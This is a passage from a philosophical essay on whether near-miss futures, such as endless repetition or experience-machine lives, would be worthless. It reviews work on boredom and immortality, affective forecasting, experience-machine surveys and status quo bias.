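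Yudkowsky can reply that he is concerned with human values, not alien ones. But humans differ in how much repetition they enjoy. One commenter on his essay asked whether he had described his own concept of boredom rather than the human one, since plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. Another contrasted people who enjoy *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who must have the new *Final Fantasy*. A third replied that most people's lives vary more than they seem to, and that most people would find anything close to video-game repetition unbearable. That is probably true, but it describes how repetition would feel to someone who can be bored.

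### Boredom and large numbers

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written on the same forum as Yudkowsky, compared two patterns in what people value. Most people would pay far less than 100 times as much to see a film 100 times as to see it once, and far less than 100 times as much to save 100 strangers as to save one. Yudkowsky treasures the first pattern as boredom but condemns the second as scope insensitivity, the failure of people's concern to grow in line with the number of things at stake. Dai asked whether the reasons for correcting one would also apply to the other.

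Dai separates how good something feels from how much it counts in people's decisions. Saving two lives doesn't feel twice as good as saving one, but people can still count it double. In principle, they could do the same with repeated pleasures. Dai adds that people already regret some of their boredom. A music lover may wish a favourite piece still moved them as it did at first, and a wife may wish she were still as deeply in love with her husband. Either might choose to edit that boredom away. But Dai doesn't think boredom is simply a mistake. People who removed some of their boredoms and kept the others might end up repeating the one thing that no longer bored them. He guesses that people who thought it through would reduce some boredoms without abolishing them all.

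Dai also points out that the comparison fails in one respect. Many people think a stranger's life matters however they feel about it, but people don't value watching a film apart from the good feelings it gives them. Humans enjoy the hundredth viewing less, which is enough to explain why it is worth less to them. This is the most obvious reason for thinking that repeats are worth little, but it doesn't apply to a mind whose pleasure never fades. Anyone who still thinks the hundredth replay is worth less to such a mind needs another reason, such as Yudkowsky's claim that novelty matters for its own sake.

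Even if a repeated experience is worth less than a new one, it matters how much less. Suppose the best feasible future contains a million different experiences, each worth 1, and the near-miss future contains just one of them, repeated a million times. If every repeat keeps a tenth of the original worth, the near-miss future is worth about 0.1 of the best one, which is bad but far from worthless. If the total grows only as the square root of the number of experiences, the ratio falls to 0.001, and with a trillion experiences it would be one in a million. So endless repetition is worthless only if the worth of each further repeat dwindles towards nothing. That seems obvious because human pleasure fades with repetition, but human experience is little guide to repetition in which the pleasure stays the same.

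### Williams on immortality

Philosophers have had a version of this dispute since Bernard Williams's essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973), which argues that any human life would become intolerable if it never ended. Williams takes his example from a play and opera about Elina Makropulos. An elixir has kept her alive for more than three centuries at a biological age of about forty. She has become cold and indifferent, so she refuses another dose and dies. According to Williams, she has lost her categorical desires, which give people a reason to go on living, such as the desire to finish writing a book. A desire for pain medication is different, because people can want relief while they are alive without wanting to stay alive.

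Williams thinks everyone would eventually have the same problem. If a person's character stays the same, everything that could interest them will sooner or later have happened. If it changes enough to give them new interests, the person who lives on will be somebody else.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin find this implausible, since three hundred years seems to them too short for everyone to run out of interests. They suspect that Williams and his followers think of human projects as books in a library, which an immortal reader would eventually finish. But people keep writing new novels, new diseases keep needing cures, and someone who rereads a novel after more experience of life may find new things in it. They also distinguish pleasures that exhaust themselves from repeatable ones, such as food, music and sex, which people can go on enjoying if they space them out. In a later paper, *Reflections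 on Meaning and Immortality*, Mitchell-Yellin argues that repetition threatens an immortal life less than the disappearance of the things the person values.

All of this concerns people who can get bored. If Williams is right, a reader's horror at endless replay may accurately predict how the reader would feel, but it doesn't settle anything about a mind that lacks boredom. But Williams objected to the idea of simply removing boredom. He thought of it as almost a form of perception, which makes people aware of how little their surroundings offer them. Removing it would leave those surroundings as poor as before.

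In *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, August Gorman compares boredom to perception, which can mislead. Someone who watches a favourite film five times in a row will find it boring, but may love it again a few months later, although the film hasn't changed. By the hundredth viewing, there may be nothing left to enjoy. Gorman calls this "insurmountable boredom" and thinks that it, unlike everyday boredom, is a real danger for immortals. Since boredom can mislead people even about films, it is likely to be a less reliable guide to minds unlike any that humans have met.

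Gorman also describes a therapist who offers a patient a pill that erases part of their memory, so they can enjoy old pleasures afresh. The patient won't be bored, so anyone who dislikes the idea must be objecting to something else, perhaps the futility of repeating the same experiences. Gorman expects people to disagree, as some reread *Harry Potter* whenever it starts to fade from memory and others don't see the point. Some people therefore still object to repetition without boredom, but their objection looks much more like a matter of temperament than the aversion to the thousandth replay did.

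### Feeling bored and being boring

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom considers people who can edit their own minds. They could abolish the feeling of boredom, but their lives might still be objectively boring, because being bored is a state of mind and being boring is a property of the life itself. His example of a very boring life without boredom is that of Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who has rewired himself to delight in carving furniture legs and still does after carving hundreds of thousands of them.

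Peer resembles Yudkowsky's mind without boredom, but he is a better test case because readers can easily see that he is enjoying himself. Most of them will probably still feel that his life lacks something. That supports the view that interestingness is a value in its own right, but it doesn't show that a life without it is worthless. Bostrom treats interestingness as one value among several, and suggests that fulfilment, unlike interestingness, may be something a person can have enough of. In a passage that Scott Alexander quotes in *Book Review*, his essay on *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom jokes that his lectures will probably interest his students less than the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. If new discoveries were all that mattered, life would get worse from infancy onward, yet hardly anyone thinks adult life is worthless.

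People may also exaggerate how boring an imagined future would be. Bostrom suggests that even a civilisation that had stopped developing could be like a kaleidoscope, which follows fixed rules but produces an endless series of new patterns. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky stipulates a mind that repeats a single experience. A near-miss future whose inhabitants only wanted less novelty than humans do might be much more like the kaleidoscope.

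Some people would accept losing boredom entirely. The essay *Utopic Nightmares* notes that people often cite eternal boredom as an argument against longer lives and better futures. It suggests that people might one day edit boredom out of themselves, once the benefits of further progress no longer justified settling for less than perfect pleasure. Boredom prompts people to look for something better, so removing it too early could leave them stuck with a mediocre life they no longer wanted to improve. This concern doesn't apply if their experience is already the best available.

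### How unfamiliar lives feel

People also misjudge the lives of other humans. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) surveyed about 2,000 students in the American Midwest and southern California. Some rated their own life satisfaction, while others predicted how someone like themselves in one of the two regions would answer. Students in both regions were equally satisfied with their own lives, but those who made predictions expected Californians to be more satisfied, largely because of the climate and cultural opportunities. Schkade and Kahneman call this a focusing illusion. People who compare two places think about the differences, and so give them more weight than they have in residents' daily lives.

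Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, studied a much harsher condition. They gave handheld computers to 49 kidney patients on regular dialysis and 49 healthy people. For a week, the devices prompted everyone at random moments to record their mood. The researchers found no clear evidence that the patients were less happy. Yet healthy people who imagined being on dialysis expected to feel much worse than the patients actually felt.

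Psychologists disagree about the size of these errors. A study of 49 patients could easily miss a modest difference in mood, and other evidence suggests that people do not adapt to everything. *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2007) used two large national surveys that followed people from before they became disabled until years afterwards. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop compared with the usual differences between people, and showed little sign of recovering. People who expect a serious disability to make their lives worse are therefore not simply mistaken. Lucas measured satisfaction with life rather than mood from moment to moment, so his findings and those of the smaller study could both be correct.

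Some of the apparent error may come from how people interpret the questions. Levine, Lench and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that people asked to predict how they will feel after an event usually think the question is about their feelings towards the event, whereas researchers later ask how they feel in general. In their studies, people predicted fairly accurately how strongly they would feel about an election result or an exam grade, and overestimated only their general feelings. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who had done much of the earlier research, replied that people also overestimate their feelings in studies where the question is clear.

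Anyone who judges a near-miss future is at risk of the focusing illusion, because the description draws attention to the one missing value. Readers who learn that a civilisation has no taste for adventure will think about that lack, although its inhabitants may think about it as rarely as Californians think about sunshine. The illusion matters less for the mind without boredom, because its life contains only one experience. That mind also does not need to adapt to anything, since Yudkowsky stipulates how it feels. For his example, these studies show only that people can be badly wrong about how an unfamiliar life feels, even when they could ask someone living it.

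Bostrom suspects people make a similar mistake about pleasure. In Clearer Thinking's interview *The path to utopia* (2024), he said people who look down on a life of pure pleasure might easily change their minds if they tried the pleasures advanced technology could provide. He may be right, but a change of mind brought on by overwhelming pleasure would not prove that such a life was good.

### Experiences that nobody can preview

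The philosopher L. A. Paul explains in *Transformative Experience* (2014) why people may need to try an experience to judge it, and why trying it may still not settle the question. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and some also change what they care about. One of her examples is the choice to become a vampire. Everyone who has done it says it is wonderful, but they are judging by a vampire's tastes, and a human deciding whether to join them cannot imagine what it would be like. Gorman applies this idea to immortality. Whether people would enjoy living forever depends on traits they may discover only after living for a very long time, so nobody should be confident about taking the elixir or refusing it.

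The mind Yudkowsky imagines is in the same position as the vampires. It would approve of its own future, but it lacks the value in dispute, so its approval doesn't show that the future is good. The human reader isn't an ideal judge either, because they have that value but can't imagine the experience from the mind's point of view.

The size of these futures makes them even harder to imagine. Counting to a billion at one number per second would take almost 32 years, and nobody can picture a billion years of anything. Gorman doubts that our intuitions about lifelong interests remain reliable when we extend them to eternity. Readers who try to imagine a universe of replays will probably picture something small, such as one mind in one room. If repeats keep some of their worth, these readers could underestimate the good in that universe, because they leave out most of the repeats. They could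 instead underestimate the waste if repeats are worth nothing, because they also fail to picture everything else the universe could have contained.

Good futures are hard to picture as well. Even after reading *Deep Utopia*, Alexander was not sure he could write a story about people in such a world whose lives would look happy and meaningful from the outside. Another *Book Review* of the book says critics of utopia often offer little more than "proof by failure of imagination". In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom suggests that the difficulty may arise partly because urgent needs hide subtler values, such as honouring ancestors or keeping a tradition alive, as daylight hides the stars. If so, people today will leave out some of the best features when they imagine a world without urgent needs. But someone could make the same excuse for a worthless future, so the argument is a reason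 to be less certain of our judgements about imagined futures but doesn't show which way they are wrong.

### Judging a world from inside and from outside

Judging a world from inside means asking how it feels to live there, while judging it from outside means asking what it is worth, which may depend on things its inhabitants don't know or care about. These questions are nearly the same if one accepts hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. For a hedonist, readers who imagine that a contented mind is bored are wrong about the most important fact, and that mind's future might be excellent.

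Whether everyone else is mistaken depends on why they object. It is a mistake to think the endless replay is worthless because the mind must be miserable. The objection that repeats add nothing does not rely on any claim about feelings, but people who make it may still be too confident. It is hard to consider endless repetition without imagining one's own boredom, and hard to tell afterwards how much that boredom affected the judgement.

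With Yudkowsky's unconscious discoverer, readers probably make the opposite error and think better of its universe than they should. Nobody can imagine the discoverer's life from inside, because it has no experiences. Readers who picture its discoveries will tend to picture someone seeing them, even if only themselves, and so add a conscious observer to a universe that has none. Correcting this error would therefore strengthen Yudkowsky's case.

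His remaining example is a mind that feels it has found the perfect lover or helped a friend when it has done neither. Readers could be right about all its feelings, and agree that they are as intense and varied as anyone's, but still object that the feelings aren't about anything real. The findings about Californians and dialysis patients don't count against this objection. People judge ordinary lives in the same way. If a man dies happy because he believes his family loved him, when they secretly despised him, people who pity him can still know that he felt happy.

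Alexander thinks the real difficulty with a utopia of perfect bliss is that people there could feel happy and find everything meaningful, yet their feelings might be "objectively wrong and contemptible". He contrasts them with a stereotypical British aristocrat who reads the newspaper, drinks tea, walks his dog and reads Jane Austen by the fire. The aristocrat really does have a dog, so nobody accuses him of cheating, even though his days are also quite repetitive.

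## What the experience machine experiments found

Yudkowsky's deluded mind, which only feels that it has helped a friend, is a variation on Nozick's experience machine. Since about 2010, philosophers have tested Nozick's original story on students and paid volunteers, varying the details to see which ones affect the answers. Their surveys are the best available measurements of how people react to a life like the one Yudkowsky imagines.

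### Nozick's two versions

In "The Experience Machine", a few pages of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who float a person in a tank and stimulate the brain, so that the person has the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. Users pick two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. While they are in the tank, they think the experiences are real. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others.

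Nozick expects readers to refuse, and he suggests three reasons. People want to do things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind or witty, so plugging in is "a kind of suicide". And they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can build. He then imagines two more machines to supply what the first one lacks. A "transformation machine" would turn users into whoever they would like to be, and a "result machine" would produce any result in the world that they would have produced themselves. He still finds these machines disturbing, because they live people's lives for them.

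In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick revises the thought experiment. Users now plug in for the rest of their lives and don't remember doing so. They can ask for some uncertainty, and friendly beings from another galaxy supply the machines. He also clarifies that he is asking whether life on the machine would be "the very best life, or tie for being best", not just whether it would be better than a life of torture.

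A life can fall short of that high standard and still be very good. Nozick even wonders whether happiness might be most of what matters, and asks how anyone could estimate the percentages. He comes closer to calling the machine life worthless in his remark about suicide, but that remark depends on his claim that a person in the tank no longer has a character.

### From refusal to the value of reality

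Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine to argue against hedonism about well-being, which implies that a life with more pleasure is better even if a machine provides the pleasure. For decades, many considered the example decisive. *The Experience Machine*, Lorenzo Buscicchi's review of the debate in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions a list of 28 scholars who wrote that the thought experiment refutes hedonism or related theories.

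He also points out that a crude version of the argument fails. Most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that there is anything wrong with not valuing it, so the fact that most people prefer reality can't by itself prove that reality is valuable. The better version is an inference to the best explanation:

1. Most people refuse the machine, although it offers more pleasure and they have no duty to stay out.
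2. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
3. The best explanation of that is that contact with reality really does make a person's life better.
4. So hedonism about well-being is false.

Someone who recoils from Yudkowsky's deluded mind and concludes that its future is bad is reasoning in much the same way. Both arguments depend on the claim that nothing else explains the reaction. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) dispute the first two steps. They say that the large majority preferring reality disappears when the story is free of distractions, and that the answers vary greatly with which life is presented as the current one.

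Matthew Silverstein, another critic, suggests that people refuse to plug in because the thought upsets them and refusing relieves the distress, which would make the refusal itself a way of seeking pleasure. Nozick told readers to ignore this distress, but people put off going to the dentist to avoid distress even when they know that a moment's pain will save them a lot of trouble. Buscicchi thinks this explains at most part of the reaction, and that nobody has shown how large a part. Pictures of bleak universes are upsetting too, so Yudkowsky's readers may reject them for a similar reason.

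### Who refuses, and what they say

The philosopher Dan Weijers has run more of these surveys than anyone else discussed here. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), he gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven versions of the story each. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84%) preferred reality. The philosophy students didn't differ significantly from the marketing students.

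Weijers also asked participants to explain their choice. Among those who refused, 34% showed imaginative resistance, for example by worrying that the machine would break down or fail to deliver the promised bliss. Another 10% showed overactive imagination, which means adding features that the thought experiment doesn't describe. A further 9% said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing", which is a fair objection to the 1974 version but not to the 1989 version.

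Buscicchi thinks the 10% may be too high because Weijers included people who found the machine scary or unnatural. Nozick objected to the machine partly because it is artificial, so someone who calls it unnatural may have understood him.

Even by Weijers's own count, misreadings don't explain most of the refusals. If we exclude everyone in the 34% and the 10%, about 37 of the 66 refusers remain, nearly three times the 13 students who accepted. The reasons these 37 gave may not all be their real reasons, though. People often can't tell why they have an intuition, and Weijers grants that some of his students may have made up a reason after the fact.

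An earlier paper, Weijers (2013), *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, offers an explanation of why readers' intuitions don't follow a thought experiment's stipulations. In this account, intuitions come from a fast, unconscious comparison between the new case and the person's past experiences. Philosophers keep their stories short to exclude irrelevant details, but readers compare them with real experiences that are full of such details. For example, readers are told that the machine works perfectly, but the computers they have used have all crashed. If Weijers is right, intuitions about a briefly described alien future are especially prone to this problem, because readers have experienced nothing similar and will still compare it with something they have experienced.

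In 2018, Guido Löhr tested whether philosophers handle the thought experiment better than laypeople by giving both groups several versions of the story. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent from one version to the next. According to Buscicchi, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality showed one of the two failures of imagination, compared with 39% of the laypeople. Some philosophers answered that they couldn't ignore a husband and son, or that a girlfriend would be sad, although Nozick had said to set such things aside.

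Published arguments contain similar mistakes. Nozick stipulates that the machine can provide the pleasures of love and friendship, but Ben Bramble objected in 2016 that it couldn't, because artificial intelligence was too primitive at language and facial expressions.

### People who are already plugged in

In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed reversing Nozick's thought experiment by asking whether people would get off an experience machine they were already on. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, they should also choose to leave this one.

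Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine they were already plugged into an experience machine. *A Response to The Experience Machine* (Ross 2022) quotes the story. On a Saturday morning, a man in a black jacket and sunglasses rings your doorbell and apologises for a terrible mistake. Your brain has been plugged into an experience machine meant for someone else, and all your experiences so far have come from a computer program. You can go back to your real life, or stay and forget the conversation.

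De Brigard varied what the visitor says about the real life. The first three versions below each went to 24 students, and The Chronicle of Higher Education reports their results. The fourth is from a follow-up, and Ross reports its result.

| What the visitor says about real life | Chose reality | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 46% |
| You are a prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 13% | 87% |
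| You are a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| It is not at all like the life you have experienced so far | 41% | 59% |

The 13% comes only from the prison version of the reversed machine, where 3 of 24 students chose reality. People often quote it as the result for the reversed machine in general, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it that way. Most people would rather be happily deceived than locked up, and someone who valued reality a good deal could make the same choice, so the result is weak evidence about whether people are attached to the life they know.

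The first version is more informative. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 35% and 72%, but even 72% is well below the 84% who chose reality in Weijers's survey. Weijers warns that De Brigard never gave his students Nozick's own story, so some of the gap may come from comparing different groups. Many commentators find the contrast between Monaco and an undescribed life striking, but the two results differ by only one student.

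De Brigard concluded that people prefer whatever life they have been living, real or not, which is a form of status quo bias. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still counts this bias among the main explanations, along with aversion to risk. He also notes that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there.

But anyone who leaves the machine also loses everyone they know. Weijers illustrates this with his own story, the Trip to Reality. A philosopher at a conference takes a pill and wakes up in the real world. It is a bit more mundane than the old one, and nearly all his friends and family either don't exist there or are in machines themselves. He finds his father, but after a few conversations he realizes that this is not the man he knew as Dad. Weijers says that far more people choose a machine life when he tells this story than when he tells Nozick's. He attributes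 the difference to status quo bias, and adds that if it is rational to want one's familiar relationships back, real or not, hedonists should be delighted.

De Brigard's critic Basil Smith also ran reversed tests. One stressed that participants who returned to reality would have to start life anew. Weijers reports that 71% of a varied sample in two countries preferred to stay in the machine, compared with 59% in De Brigard's study, and he considers the two results fairly similar. Smith, however, says his nine tests in three countries produced the opposite of De Brigard's findings. At least some of the disagreement comes from the wording, since Smith also tried versions in which reality would contain the same people and nothing would be lost.

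### Choosing for a stranger

De Brigard moved the status quo from reality to the machine, so his version is no more neutral than Nozick's. Weijers tried to remove the status quo with a story about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones happened in reality. He must now choose one permanently. Weijers told participants to ignore the effects on other people, assume that the machine always works, and decide what is best for Boris.

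About 55% of the students chose the machine for him. With a sample of around 80, this is not clearly different from an even split, but it is far above the 16% who accepted Nozick's machine for themselves. An earlier run at Victoria University of Wellington used a version of the story in which people in the machine still made their own decisions, rather than merely feeling as if they did. In that run, 60% of 124 students chose the machine.

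Weijers also tested intermediate versions of the scenario and used them to break down the 40-point rise in his 2018 conference slides, *Experience Machine Experiments*. Removing irrelevant features from Nozick's story while leaving the choice with the reader added 16 points, asking about a stranger added 12, and giving the stranger a life already divided between machine and reality added the last 12.

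If the last step measures status quo bias, the bias accounts for less than a third of the rise. Weijers hoped that choosing for a stranger would also reduce the bias, which could bring its share up to 60%. But besides dividing Boris's past, the last step told students that his real life had been the unpleasant half, and some may have chosen the machine for that reason. So status quo bias probably matters, but these numbers don't show that it is the main reason people refuse the machine.

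Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, reports that hedonists took such results to mean that there is no widespread intuition against their view. That doesn't follow, for a reason Cosker-Rowland gives in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017). Boris's machine life is much more enjoyable than his real one, so someone who thinks that pleasure and reality are both good for him, but that pleasure counts for more, will choose the machine without being a hedonist. The same view fits De Brigard's results, where a large majority preferred the machine to prison but participants split about evenly between the machine and Monaco.

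### Family, friends and pills

Weijers then asked how much of people's attachment to reality is attachment to the people in it. His 2018 slides describe a survey of 140 Americans who had at least finished high school, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. In the survey's story, set in 2062, participants can move permanently into a machine they have already tried, where life is more enjoyable, more varied and free of illness. They will meet enhanced versions of their favourite people there, but no real people. When told to ignore the effects on others, 42% said they should accept.

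Another 101 people read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own, and they would never see them again either way. In this version, 68% said they should accept.

The 26-point gap suggests that, as Nozick thought, many people value something beyond how their lives feel, and that a lot of it is the company of real people. The gap might seem to count against Nozick, since the machine's experiences are just as unreal in the second version. But the first group knew that the machine would provide even better versions of their family, and were told not to consider how the real ones would cope. If only experiences mattered to them, they had no reason to prefer the real family. Weijers infers that reality is about half as valuable without family and friends. The share of people who refused did fall by nearly half, from 58% to 32%, but a small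 loss of value could have caused this by changing the minds of many people who were close to undecided.

The slides also report that, in the first survey, people who were more interested in virtual reality and people who had felt depressed more often in the past week were more likely to accept the machine. Weijers calls this part fishing, because he tested many traits without correcting for how many he tested. These links mostly disappeared in the second survey.

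The method of delivery also affects people's answers. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that 29% of participants would accept an experience machine, but 53% would accept an experience pill. Buscicchi objects to reading this as a dislike of tanks and electrodes, because the pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. Someone who takes it still lives in the real world with real friends. Their joy may not suit their circumstances, but they aren't deceived about them. The pill is a more familiar technology and also involves a smaller loss of reality, so the results don't show how much each difference matters.

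### Whether a survey can test the machine

Smith thinks that surveys of this kind can't show how people would react to learning that their whole life was a simulation, however large the sample. He argued in 2011 that someone who really learned this would feel confused, incredulous and afraid, whereas a student filling in a form feels none of these things. The student also tends to answer as the person they would like to be. Researchers can't ask people who have been through the real event instead, because no one has.

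Weijers (2012), in *We Can Test the Experience Machine*, replies that the surveys don't need to predict what people would actually choose. Nozick and De Brigard wanted to know what people value, and a calm person's opinion about which life is better is probably a more reliable guide to that than a panicked choice. Weijers adds that if Smith's objection made the students' answers useless, it would also make philosophers' answers useless, since philosophers are just as calm when they read Nozick.

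In his reply, *Affect, Rationality, and the Experience Machine* (2012), Smith accepts much of the second point. He exempts thought experiments that need only imagination and logic from his limits, but agrees that the limits apply to many thought experiments about morality. He doesn't concede the first point, arguing that calm people may well be more rational, but that Weijers has given no reason to think their answers reveal what they deeply and stably care about.

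Weijers has the stronger argument about predictions. A forecast of how people would behave in an imagined future doesn't help anyone judge what that future is worth. But part of Smith's complaint still holds, because people who have never lived in a machine don't know what such a life is like, and being calm doesn't help them find out. Yudkowsky's readers are in a worse position than De Brigard's students, who only had to imagine an ordinary life with a surprising cause.

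### Lives that feel identical

Some philosophers now compare two lives instead of asking whether anyone would plug in. In Roger Crisp's (2006) version, one person writes a great novel, makes important discoveries, and is brave, witty and loved. Another has exactly the same experiences, but in an experience machine. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them, but most of us sense that they aren't. Eden Lin (2016) defends this design by arguing that the lives differ only in their relation to reality. Nobody has to leave a familiar life, so status quo bias can't influence the judgment.

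Shelly Kagan's 1994 case has the same structure. It describes a happy businessman whose family and colleagues only pretend to care about him. Even Weijers, who thinks status quo bias spoils Nozick's original, says this case seems free of it.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect another bias. Only the real novelist contributes something to the world, so readers may be admiring that life as morally better while believing that they are judging which life is better for the person living it.

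Cosker-Rowland gave 81 people on Mechanical Turk a revised story about Boris, who must choose between real life and the machine. In this version, half of his most enjoyable experiences have been real and half have come from the machine. The rest of his life will be equally long and happy whichever he chooses, the machine won't break down, and he will forget having chosen. Seventy-three participants said that Boris should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or had thought, contrary to the story, that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

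The form had no box for saying that the two lives were equally good. Buscicchi thinks this severely undermines the result, because a convinced hedonist had no correct answer to tick. Cosker-Rowland had considered this objection and has a good reply. Participants also explained their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, while most said that reality matters in itself. Indifferent people should also have split about evenly between the boxes. The missing box therefore probably changed few answers.

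A different difficulty, which Weijers and Nicholls call the freebie problem, is harder to solve. Suppose someone is 95% sure that only pleasure matters and thinks there is a 5% chance that reality matters too. The two lives are equally pleasant, so the real one might be better and can't be worse, and this person should always choose it. Cosker-Rowland's result could therefore come from people who are nearly certain of hedonism, people who think reality matters a little, or people who think it matters more than anything else. To find out how much people value reality, one has to make them give something up for it, as Nozick did.

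The surveys fit the view that people value both enjoyment and contact with reality. More than 90% choose reality when they lose nothing by it, but the students divide about evenly when the machine offers Boris far more enjoyment. No single group answered both versions, and American online workers may differ from first-year students. Still, this pattern would be hard to explain if most people didn't care about reality, or if they thought a life without it was worthless. The people who picked the machine for Boris, and the 68% who picked it for themselves after their families had gone, judged a wholly illusory life better than an ordinary real one.

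### A universe of experience machines

Only some of these findings carry over to a future full of minds like Yudkowsky's. Attachment to a familiar life should not, because Yudkowsky's mind has no earlier life to give up and has known only its illusions. To the extent that people refuse Nozick's machine because they don't want to leave their current lives, their refusal is not evidence about that mind. Lin's comparison is more relevant, because a reader who judges the future from outside is also weighing two kinds of existence, and the preference for the real one remains when nobody has to leave one life for another.

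The worry about dependants also doesn't apply in a universe where every mind lives in an illusion, because nobody is left outside who needs help. Students who refused the machine because they had responsibilities to others were breaking Nozick's rules, but it was a natural reason to give when other people would go on living outside it.

Other considerations get stronger as the machines spread. If one person plugs in, other people go on writing novels and curing diseases, but if everyone does, all real discoveries and friendships stop. The surveys told people to consider only what was best for Boris or for themselves, so the answers don't show how much this larger loss would matter. The moral concerns that researchers try to exclude may also belong in a judgement about a whole future. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can dismiss the thought that someone writing novels inside the machine adds nothing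 to the world when judging that person's well-being, but not when judging the value of the world.

It also matters whether the minds are alone. Nozick imagines a tank in which everyone floats together and the machine gives them all a shared illusion. He still objects to this, but less. People there would be wrong about the trees and the buildings but right that someone loved them. The company of real people seems to explain much of how participants answered Weijers's 2018 surveys, so many of them might mind the shared tank much less than the private one. Yudkowsky's mind is the worst off, because its lover and its friend don't exist anywhere.

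K. Inglis came closer than the others to asking about such a future. In a 2021 study, the first on this subject at a Chinese university, she described a "universal pure pleasure machine" that gives a constant, heroin-like high with no virtual world, and asked participants to imagine every sentient being plugged into one. According to Buscicchi, 5.3% said yes when she asked "is this a good future that we should desire to achieve?"

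Buscicchi suspects that some participants imagined the bliss as boring, or found it disgusting because it resembled drug addiction. He also worries that the word "every" prompts people to think about morality rather than well-being. This second criticism is fair against Inglis's argument against hedonism, but it hardly weakens her study as evidence about imagined futures, because there we also want to know people's moral judgments. A bigger limitation is that her future isn't much of a near miss. Nobody in it seems to fall in love or discover anything, so participants were rejecting a world without variety, relationships or thought, as well as without contact with reality.

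The 5.3% is far below the 68% of Weijers's participants who would move into a machine once everyone they loved had done so. The studies were run in different countries, and the rich simulated life in Weijers's scenario is more attractive than the permanent high in Inglis's. Weijers's participants were also deciding whether to follow family who had already gone, while Inglis's were asked whether the human race should aim for such a future. A person could consistently refuse to aim for it and still join if it had already happened. Participants who answered no to Inglis may have thought the future she described was no better than extinction, or only that people could do better.

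## Status quo bias and the defence of preferring what exists

De Brigard's and Weijers's results suggest that some people refuse the experience machine because they do not want to leave the life they know. Readers who recoil from a near-miss future may likewise be reluctant to leave the world they know. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, count a preference for the status quo as a bias only when it is inappropriate, since people often have good reasons to keep what they have. A critic who accuses someone of this bias therefore has to show both that the person favours the present because it is the present and that this is a mistake.

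### How far a label can move a choice

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. One question asked how a national safety commission should divide its budget between safer cars and safer highways, with four possible splits. Among students who weren't told the current split, 18% chose to spend 70% on cars and 30% on highways. Among those told that the commission already used this split, 52% chose it. Among those told that the commission used a different split, 16% chose the 70/30 split. Each student saw only one version of the question, so these differences don't reflect students changing their minds.

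Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated two of the questions with 311 American online workers, and those two plus two more with another 316. They found the bias in the questions about budgets, investments and job offers, but little or none when people chose the colour of a car. They suggest that people see no downside to changing the colour but can imagine hidden downsides to changing jobs. Some participants may also have taken the commission's existing budget as a sign that somebody had thought it through. So part of the measured effect could be sensible caution.

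Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled their questions to estimate the size of the effect. If N is the percentage of people who would choose an option when nothing is the status quo, then:

*share when the option is the status quo = 17 + 0.83 × N*

*share when something else is the status quo = 0.83 × N*

Two equally popular options would therefore split 59 to 41 in favour of whichever was already in place. But the formula implies a much smaller effect on lopsided choices. If only 10% of people preferred some near-miss future to the present, about 12% would have preferred it had neither been the status quo. An effect of this size could decide a close choice, but it could not produce nearly unanimous rejection.

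People may be much more attached to a real way of life than to an imaginary budget. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and only 5.7% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and only 5.8% wanted to pay for the better one. The customers were not randomly assigned to their service, and those used to power cuts may have bought candles and stopped minding. Still, the gap is far larger than we would expect from the students' answers, and people may be even more attached to their whole way of life, which is much more familiar to them than an electricity tariff.

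### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to detect the bias in moral judgements, where there is no neutral version of the question to compare. Their main example is a safe technology for raising human intelligence, which many people think would have bad consequences overall. The test works like this:

1. Take a change to some quantity that people expect to make things worse, such as an increase in intelligence.
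2. Ask them about a change to the same quantity in the opposite direction, here a decrease in intelligence.
3. If they think that this would also make things worse, they are committed to saying that the present level is better than any nearby level, and they owe an explanation of why.
4. If they can't give one, suspect status quo bias.

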